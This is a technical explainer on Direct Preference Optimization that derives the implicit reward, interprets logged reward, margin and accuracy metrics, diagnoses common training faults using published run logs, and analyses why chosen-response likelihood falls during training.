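# Reward Accuracy and Reward Margins as Diagnostics in Preference Fine-Tuning of Language Models

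## How preference training gives a language model a reward

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, show it pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled, and adjust its parameters so that it favours the better kind. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the many models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

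Although DPO has no scoring model, the software that runs it still logs a reward for the chosen responses, a reward for the rejected responses, the margin between the two, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. In DPO, a reward is a rescaled change in probability, though the name suggests a score for quality. A little algebra shows why this quantity is called a reward.

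### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In an example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a language model writes two responses and a human labeller picks one. For their dialogue experiments they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 conversations, each ending in two machine-written replies and a human's preference between them. In another experiment they replaced the human labeller with a sentiment classifier. A model wrote four continuations to each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, and the classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening.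 According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, meaning that a strong language model judges the outputs of other models. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

The "chosen" response is therefore whichever one the labeller favoured, so the label reflects the labeller's biases. Lambert mentions that GPT-4, when used as a judge, is biased towards long answers and text resembling its own. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that standard DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, and that datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt.

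### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

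Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of $y$, and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The model is then called a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so long responses have very low log-probabilities. If every token has probability one half, a 200-token response has a log-probability of about −139, and a 100-token response has one of about −69. The log-probability alone therefore reflects length at least as much as anything a reader would care about.

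DPO compares it with the same number from a second, frozen model, the reference model. This is normally a copy of the policy from before preference training, which is the default in Hugging Face's software. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the responses in the pairs when they have it. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference, so that the text in the pairs is not too different from what the reference would write.

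The log-ratio is the policy's log-probability for a response minus the reference model's. A log-ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce that exact response. In a 200-token response, a 5% increase in the probability of each token is enough for a log-ratio this large.

### From preferences to rewards

The link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

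$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

RLHF fits a reward function to the pairs under this model and then looks for the policy that does best on the following objective:

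$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another; Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, write it out as a sum, which for a policy and its reference model is

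$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the log-ratio averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

### Solving for the reward

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they merge into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

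$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side looks almost like another KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominator, added up over all responses, need not come to one and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs this at the cost of an extra term, $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, and its minimum is zero, at the point where the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

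$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. If one response has a reward higher than another's by exactly $\beta$, the odds between the two shift by a factor of about 2.7 in its favour. A small beta thus lets modest differences in reward move the policy a long way. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

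$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which drops out in the subtraction, and the intractable sum goes with it. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable leads to the DPO loss:

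$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\hat r$ the implicit reward, which is the reward just derived without its $Z(x)$ term and with the policy in training in place of the ideal one:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

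These are the rewards in the training log, and the difference between them is the reward margin. The loss for each pair depends only on this margin, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged.

Beta also determines how large a reward a given log-ratio produces, since the reward is beta times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* for its Tinker training service also suggests starting at 0.1. The log-ratio of 10 from the earlier example gives a reward of 1 when beta is 0.1 and 5 when beta is 0.5.

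The implicit reward has a definite meaning at every step of training, even though a policy halfway through training is not the best policy for the labellers' rewards. It is a reward function for which the current policy would be optimal. We cannot tell from the formula whether this function resembles what the labellers had in mind.

### What a reward of zero means

An implicit reward of zero means that the policy gives a response the same probability as the reference model does. The reward is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. It does not measure quality, so an excellent answer to which the reference model already gave a high probability can stay near zero for a whole run, and a poor answer can get a positive reward if training makes it more probable. The responses to a prompt cannot all have positive rewards, because their probabilities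 must add up to one.

The other limitation is that the logged reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent functions has exactly one member of the form $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The DPO reward is that member, and preference labels provide no basis for choosing its zero point over any other.

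To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that beta is 1, each of two prompts has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one half.

| Prompt | Response | Underlying reward | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 2 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| A | second | 0 | 0.12 | −1.43 |
| B | first | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
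| B | second | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both responses to prompt B are better than any response to prompt A, yet their implicit rewards are lower than that of A's first response. This is because B's responses are equally good, so training did not change the policy on that prompt. The differences within each prompt are preserved, at 2 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B. An average chosen reward over many prompts therefore mixes rewards with different zero points, while the average margin does not have this problem.

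Comparing margins across prompts relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that labellers are equally noisy on every prompt. If the noise varies between prompts, Khorasani and colleagues show that the labels determine only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. A large reward difference on a confusing prompt can then produce the same choices as a small one on a clear prompt.

### Explicit reward models

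The scoring model of RLHF is an explicit reward model, a network separate from the policy. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Developers train it on the same kind of pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit reward models can have the same base model, data and loss, and differ only in how the reward is computed. This difference matters when reading a log, because raising the implicit reward of a response means making the policy more likely to write it, whereas an explicit score can rise without any change in what any model writes.

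The training logs are similar to those for DPO. *Reward Trainer*, a manual page for this kind of training, lists accuracy and average margin, defined as in DPO, along with the mean, minimum and maximum reward. The zero point is also a convention, but a different one from DPO's. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an optional loss that penalizes the squared sum of the two rewards in a pair, which pulls scores towards an average of zero. With that loss, a score of zero is roughly a typical score and has no connection with a reference model.

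Implicit reward models are often less accurate than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback pairs. The implicit models tended to be less accurate on unseen pairs, especially when the responses were paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is because implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response. In the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a DPO-trained Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters averages 55.4 as a reward model, while an explicit reward model of similar size averages 70.0, but this comparison is less controlled because the two models were trained differently.

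A model can also be good at judging responses without being able to write correct ones. Razin and colleagues built a dataset in which each prompt describes a graph, each chosen response is a Hamiltonian cycle (a route that visits every point once and returns to the start), and each rejected response is an ordering of the points that does not form such a cycle. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, picked the valid cycle in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to produce a cycle itself, it never got one right, even for the graphs it had trained on. The researchers also prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about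 148, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance would still almost never write a correct answer.

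## Computing the four numbers and checking the first steps of a run

The rewards in a DPO log are computed from beta and four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the two models give the following values.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −115 |
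| Log-probability under the policy | −126 | −136 |
| Log-ratio | −6 | −21 |
| Implicit reward | −0.6 | −2.1 |

The reward margin is −0.6 minus −2.1, which is 1.5, and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(1.5) = 0.201$. The pair counts as correct because the chosen reward is higher. But the policy is about 400 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response, and about 1.3 billion times less likely to write the rejected one. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.6 would give the same margin and loss, so only the separate rewards show whether the chosen response gained or lost probability.

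### What the libraries log

TRL averages these quantities over many pairs and logs them as `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` and `rewards/margins`. The fourth number, `rewards/accuracies`, is the share of correct pairs. Tinker's names for the four are `chosen_reward`, `rejected_reward`, `margin` and `accuracy`. The training library of the research institute Ai2 adds `rewards/average`, the mean of the chosen and rejected rewards, which would be −1.35 for the pair above. A steady fall in this average means that the responses in the data are becoming less likely overall.

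Sets of pairs with the same average margin can have different average losses. A second pair with a margin of −1.5 has a loss of 1.701. Across this pair and the worked pair, the average margin is 0, but the average loss is 0.951, well above the 0.693 of a single pair with a margin of 0. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average margin. A large gap between the two means that margins differ widely from pair to pair.

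This rule helps with a puzzling sample log in the DPO guide from Thinking Machines. At step 50 the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021. The loss is 0.684. With an average margin of 0.0021 it could not have been lower than 0.692, so 0.0215 must be the true margin. The logged margin is smaller by a factor of ten, which suggests that the code multiplied by beta (0.1 in the guide's example) twice. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* runs the loss function on two invented pairs whose log-ratios differ by 1.0 and 1.5, and correctly gets a margin of 0.125 at a beta of 0.1. Example code from Fireworks AI, another training service, leaves beta out of the margin and would log 15 for the worked pair. Subtracting the rejected reward from the chosen reward by hand is a quick way to find out which convention a library follows.

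The log-probabilities that TRL logs as `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` are also ambiguous. Hugging Face describes the first as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens in the chosen response, which sounds like an average per token. But its published logs suggest that the values are totals for whole responses, averaged over many responses. The model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, lists chosen log-probabilities between −254 and −300. An average of −254 per token would correspond to a probability of about one in $10^{110}$ for each token, which is absurdly low.

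The rewards on the same card confirm this. Dividing a logged chosen reward by beta gives the log-ratio, and subtracting that from the logged log-probability should give the reference model's value, which never changes. With a beta of 0.1, the result is about −254.2 at steps 100, 200 and 5,800. The card dates from 2023, but the current TRL manual still defines the reward using the probability of the whole response, and it lists a separate loss type, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides by the number of tokens. Fireworks AI's code also sums over tokens.

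Ties count as errors in reward accuracy. An earlier version of Hugging Face's TRL manual defines accuracy with a strict "greater than" sign, and the current wording is "higher than". Fireworks AI's code scores a pair 1 if its margin is above zero and 0 otherwise. The treatment of ties hardly matters in the middle of a run, when they are rare, but it affects the first reading.

Three other entries in a TRL log are easy to misread. `logits/chosen` and `logits/rejected` are averages of the raw scores that the model computes before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the average score is a poor guide to how likely a response is. In the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a related model, the chosen logits rose from −2.25 to −0.15 during the run while the chosen log-probability fell from −246 to −336.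 The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* uses the name `logits` for a different quantity, the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 15 for the worked pair. The third entry, `mean_token_accuracy`, is the share of tokens in the chosen response that the model ranked as most likely. Its calculation uses neither the rejected response nor the reference model.

### The reading at step zero

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so every log-ratio, both rewards and the margin are zero. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693, for any data and any beta. The accuracy is uninformative at this point because every pair is a tie, and neither 0% nor a value near 50% is cause for concern. The strict rule gives 0%, but tiny rounding differences between the two models can break the ties at random and bring the accuracy near 50%.

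By default, TRL writes its first log entry after 10 steps, reports the average loss over those steps, and runs no evaluation before training, so the log omits the starting values. Turning on `logging_first_step` and `eval_on_start` adds them. The library Twinkle also logs the reference model's log-probabilities next to the policy's, so the two can be compared directly.

If the starting loss is not 0.693, the average margin helps identify the cause. When the two models disagree at random, the margins scatter around zero, but the average loss is above 0.693 because the loss is convex. For example, margins of 1 and −1 average to zero, but their average loss is 0.813. An average starting margin clearly above or below zero indicates a systematic difference between the models, such as a reference model that went through a different stage of training.

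### The course of a published run

WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics*, a chapter of an online course, gives an illustrative log for a small model. At step 5, the loss is 0.682, the margin is 0.03 and the accuracy is 52%. By step 45, the loss is 0.210, the margin is 1.56 and the accuracy is 92%. The chosen reward has risen to 0.92 and the rejected reward has fallen to −0.64. WalkingLabs presents this pattern as healthy and lists a falling chosen reward as a warning sign.

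Larger runs often look different. The *zephyr-7b-beta* card contains a full record of a three-epoch run, in which the model saw every training pair three times. Hugging Face trained the model on UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had ranked, in batches of 32 pairs with a learning rate of 5e-7, and evaluated it every 100 steps. In the excerpt below, everything except the training loss comes from evaluation pairs.

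| Step | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 400 | 0.554 | 0.496 | −0.02 | −1.53 | 1.51 | 80% |
| 1,900 | 0.497 | 0.529 | −0.53 | −1.96 | 1.42 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 0.092 | 0.537 | −1.14 | −3.16 | 2.02 | 78% |
| 3,800 | 0.135 | 0.602 | −1.87 | −4.24 | 2.38 | 83% |
| 3,900 | 0.022 | 0.612 | −2.33 | −4.92 | 2.59 | 83% |
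| 5,800 | 0.005 | 0.752 | −4.52 | −8.31 | 3.79 | 78% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came before step 100. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a small shift in the right direction is enough to make a pair correct, and the margin can then keep growing without changing accuracy. The later fluctuations, between 70% and 88% over the full log, are probably mostly noise. Every accuracy on the card is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each was computed from 64 pairs, in which case one pair changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

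The training loss dropped each time the model began another pass over pairs it had already trained on. It stayed around 0.5 throughout the first epoch, then fell to 0.09 at the start of the second and 0.02 at the start of the third. The evaluation loss shows no such drops. It was lowest at step 400, less than a quarter of the way through the first epoch, and ended at 0.752, worse than the 0.693 of a model with no preference training. But the average margin kept growing. If every evaluation pair had had the final margin of 3.79, the loss would have been about 0.02, so a minority of pairs with large negative margins must account for most of the final loss.

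None of this points to a bug. Hugging Face reported that the finished model was the highest-ranked chat model of its size on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval when it was released. A rising evaluation loss after the first epoch is a sign of overfitting to the pairs, but it doesn't show whether the model's own responses got worse.

The *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* run lasted one epoch and was smoother. At step 100 the evaluation loss was 0.679, close to its starting value, and the chosen and rejected rewards were slightly positive, at 0.05 and 0.01. The accuracy was already 70%, although the margin was only 0.03. By step 900 the loss had fallen to 0.548 and the margin had grown to 0.66, but the accuracy had risen only to 74%. The chosen reward ended at −0.86 and the rejected reward at −1.53. The logged values imply a beta of 0.01, so these rewards are on a different scale from those of the other run.

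In both runs the chosen reward was briefly positive and then fell, so both would count as faulty under WalkingLabs' rule. Hugging Face's manual, which fits the logs better, says that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely. A falling chosen reward is therefore weak evidence of an implementation fault.

### Faults that separate the two models at the start

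A wrong reference model is the most obvious reason for a starting loss other than 0.693. The risk is greatest when someone overrides TRL's default by supplying a reference model by hand, or reuses stored reference log-probabilities. Many developers compute these once, before training, to save memory. Fireworks AI warns that such a cache becomes invalid if the run then starts from a different model. In another example, it advises tying each cache to a specific tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a specific revision of the base model.

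Adapters can also cause confusion about the reference model. LoRA, a common way of saving memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the adapter. In a GitHub thread about a notebook for training Mistral 7B with DPO, one user pointed out that LoRA needs no separate reference model, since the trainer can get the reference log-probabilities from the model without its adapter. Another user solved a problem by deleting the reference model from the code. Using the model without its adapter as the reference works if the adapter is new, but if the adapter already contains the earlier supervised fine-tuning, the reference will be the model from before that stage and the rewards will not start at zero.

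The opposite mistake is to let the policy and the reference model share weights, so that every update changes both. All rewards then stay at zero and the loss stays at 0.693 for the whole run, which looks like a learning rate that is far too low. But with shared weights, the log-probabilities `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` still move, because the loss produces gradients for the policy, whereas they barely move with a tiny learning rate.

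TRL's `sync_ref_model` option, which is off by default, produces a pattern that could be mistaken for a fault. Every 512 steps, the trainer replaces the reference model with a blend of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. The rewards will tend to jump towards zero at each replacement, because the policy is suddenly closer to the reference model.

Dropout can also make two identical models assign slightly different log-probabilities to the same text, because it switches off random parts of a network during training. TRL turns dropout off in both models by default. EasyDeL, another training library, does the same, and the stated reason is to make behaviour deterministic.

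A subtler cause of non-zero starting rewards is a difference in numerical precision between the policy and the reference model. If a user gives TRL the name of a model, it loads the weights in 32-bit precision by default. The usual loading function in Hugging Face's Transformers library takes the precision from the model's own settings, which is often 16-bit. A user who names the policy but loads the reference model separately can therefore be comparing two versions of the same weights at different precisions. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over a 200-token response, or a reward of 0.2 at a beta of 0.1. That is as large as the margin of the Zephyr run at step 100. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and leave a reward of around 0.01, which is harmless.

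### Faults in the text and the labels

A starting loss of 0.693 shows only that the two models assign the same probabilities to the responses. They also do so when both are given the same damaged text, so finding faults in the data requires other checks.

Chat models expect a template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. TRL applies the template automatically when the dataset stores conversations as lists of messages, but leaves plain text unchanged. The loss starts at 0.693 with or without the template, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The most likely sign is an unusually low `logps/chosen` at the start, because the text lacks the layout the model was trained on. Running the same pairs through the correct template gives a baseline for that value.

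The damage is greater if the formatting differs between the two responses in a pair. Fireworks AI lists this as a common pitfall and recommends identical prompt text before both. If every chosen response has a marker that every rejected response lacks, the policy can separate the pairs by the marker alone, and accuracy may approach 100% within a few steps while the model learns nothing about quality. A near-perfect score that early is suspicious on ordinary preference data, since the two Zephyr runs had reached only 73% and 70% after 100 steps.

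Truncation has the opposite effect and limits how much the curves can improve. By default, TRL cuts every sequence to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. After a 1,000-token prompt, only the first 24 tokens of each response remain. If those tokens are the same in both responses, the pair is a permanent tie, which adds 0.693 to the total loss and counts as an error however long training continues. Truncation also removes examples of how good responses end. Counting the pairs over the limit before training shows this problem more reliably than any curve. For models that also take images, Hugging Face recommends removing the limit, because truncation can cut out image tokens and cause errors.

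Training curves don't reveal swapped labels. If every chosen response is the worse one, the loss still falls and the accuracy still rises, because the policy learns whatever order the dataset gives it. WalkingLabs gives the example of a model trained on pairs that mark toxic responses as chosen, which learns to prefer them while its loss curve looks normal. Labels can be swapped during data loading. In *Tutorial 403*, Thinking Machines' software exchanges the two responses and reverses the label in the same operation, but a hand-written script might do only one of these. Swapped labels can be caught by reading some pairs as the trainer receives them, or by evaluating on a small set that someone has checked by hand. On that set, a model trained on swapped labels should have an accuracy below 50% and a negative margin.

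Swapping only some of the labels does affect the curves, though mildly. If a random 10% of labels are swapped and the rest are perfectly predictable, a model's expected accuracy on unseen pairs is at most 90%, and its expected loss on them is at least 0.325. The training loss can go lower, since a model can memorize swapped labels. TRL has a `robust` loss type for such data. It takes an estimate of the share of swapped labels, and the manual gives 0.1 as a typical value.

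### Learning rates that are too low or too high

Suitable learning rates for DPO are low and differ between full fine-tuning and adapters. TRL's default is 1e-6, but Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters. Thinking Machines recommends 1e-6 to 1e-5 in its guide and allows up to 5e-5 in its tutorial. If the rate is too low, the loss stays near 0.69 and the margin stays near zero.

A slow start alone does not prove this, since most runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. In the *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* run, the warm-up took the first tenth of training, or about 96 steps. The evaluation loss was still 0.679 at step 100 but fell to 0.615 by step 200. In Thinking Machines' sample log, accuracy is only 57% when the run is 8% complete. It makes sense to wait until the warm-up is over before raising the learning rate.

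According to WalkingLabs, when the learning rate is too high, the loss typically drops and then spikes, though an unusual batch can have the same effect. A loss that goes almost straight to zero is a sign of memorization. Very large rewards also warrant a closer look. In *DPO*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user asked what it meant that the chosen reward had climbed to 15 and the rejected reward had fallen to −35. The reply correctly explained that these were scaled differences in log-probability, but nobody asked about the learning rate or beta.

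At TRL's default beta of 0.1, those rewards would correspond to log-ratios of 150 and −350. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the reference model must have given the chosen responses an average log-probability of −150 or lower, which is possible for long responses. A pair with a margin of 50 has a loss of practically zero and almost no further effect on the policy. For comparison, the three-epoch Zephyr run, which used the same beta, ended with rewards of −4.5 and −8.3. The forum user's policy had probably moved much further from its reference model than the task required, and a lower learning rate or fewer steps would have been the first thing to try.

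## Explaining why both rewards fall while the margin grows

Both Zephyr runs ended with a negative chosen reward, although the margin kept growing. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. There are several explanations, most of which can hold in the same run, though a few make conflicting predictions.

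### What the loss allows

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so subtracting 5 from both leaves the loss unchanged. With a beta of 0.1, however, that subtraction divides each response's probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, only two of which appear in the data, and beta is 0.1. The table compares two policies that training might produce from the same reference model.

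| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Reward under A | Policy B | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.069 | 0.727 | 0.060 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.300 | 0.073 | −0.170 |
| Third, not in the data | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.136 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both policies have a margin of 0.230, a loss of 0.585 and an accuracy of 100%. Policy B behaves as most people would expect from the labels. Policy A produces the third response 78% of the time. No logged metric tracks that response, which might be better than the chosen one or might be gibberish.

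Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way. The new policy also minimizes the loss. For example, dividing policy A's first two probabilities by 100 would give the third response 99.8% and leave the margin at 0.230. This freedom would disappear only if the data contained every possible response to the prompt, which never happens with text.

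The common factor can also be greater than one, so the loss allows both rewards to rise as well. The form of the loss therefore explains why the chosen reward can fall, but not why it so often does. To explain that, we need to look at how an update changes the model.

### One gradient step on one pair

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and the probabilities change as a result. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected response. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

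$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta c\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad c = \sigma(-\text{margin})$$

The factor $c$ is 0.5 at the start of training and falls as the margin grows, to 0.18 at a margin of 1.5. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\beta c\,(g_c - g_r)$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a response then changes by the inner product of this step with the response's own gradient. Writing $C$ for $\eta\beta c$, we get

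$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, and the reward margin by beta times that. A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot shrink the margin of the pair it trains on. But the chosen log-probability can still fall, and it does whenever the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen gradient.

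*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these equations and calls the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the gradient of the other. The table below illustrates the three possible outcomes with invented numbers. Its last three columns are in units of $C$.

| $\|g_c\|^2$ | $\|g_r\|^2$ | $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
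|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

Because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the chosen response's reward can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen gradient and points in a similar direction. Specifically, the cosine of the angle between the gradients must exceed the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected gradient's length. In the middle row, the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio is 0.67, so this condition holds.

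Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer in their runs. This is unsurprising, because unlikely tokens contribute a lot to the gradient, while tokens that already have high probability contribute almost nothing. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses raises the probability of their tokens, which shortens $g_c$. Lowering the probability of the rejected response during DPO lengthens $g_r$.

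The equations describe plain gradient descent on one pair. Most trainers average over a batch and use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so the exact threshold will differ in practice.

### Why similar responses meet the condition

Similar responses tend to have similar gradients. Yuan and colleagues analyze, token by token, two responses that differ in one word, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative".

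Both responses have the same tokens and contexts before the differing word, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel. At the differing word, the update makes "positive" more likely and "negative" less likely, as intended. After it, both responses continue with the same words in slightly different contexts. The update raises the probability of those words after "positive" and lowers it after "negative", but the contexts are so similar that each push affects both responses. Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen context as in the rejected one. Under that assumption, the downward push is stronger, so every shared word after the difference becomes slightly less likely in the chosen response too. If the ending is long enough, these losses outweigh the gain on "positive".

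They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to label the sentiment of tweets. Every version of the data had the same labels but different wording. The chosen log-probability rose when each response was a single word, fell when "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" followed it. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for single words, positive when the label was followed by other words, and larger for the longer ending. For individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed away from each other, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

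Most preference data differs from this case because the two responses rarely share a long run of identical words. For ordinary pairs, a useful measure of similarity has to be based on the model's internals.

### Token and hidden embeddings

A language model converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. It then scores each possible next token $z$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with that token's unembedding vector $W_z$. Razin and colleagues analyse training in terms of these vectors. To simplify the analysis, they treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change freely, and they assume an infinitely small learning rate.

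Consider a single pair whose responses are one token each. Training moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, because this raises the chosen score relative to the rejected score. But the same movement changes the score of every other token. In their first theorem, Razin and colleagues show that the chosen log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_c, W_r\rangle + \sum_{z \neq c,r} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

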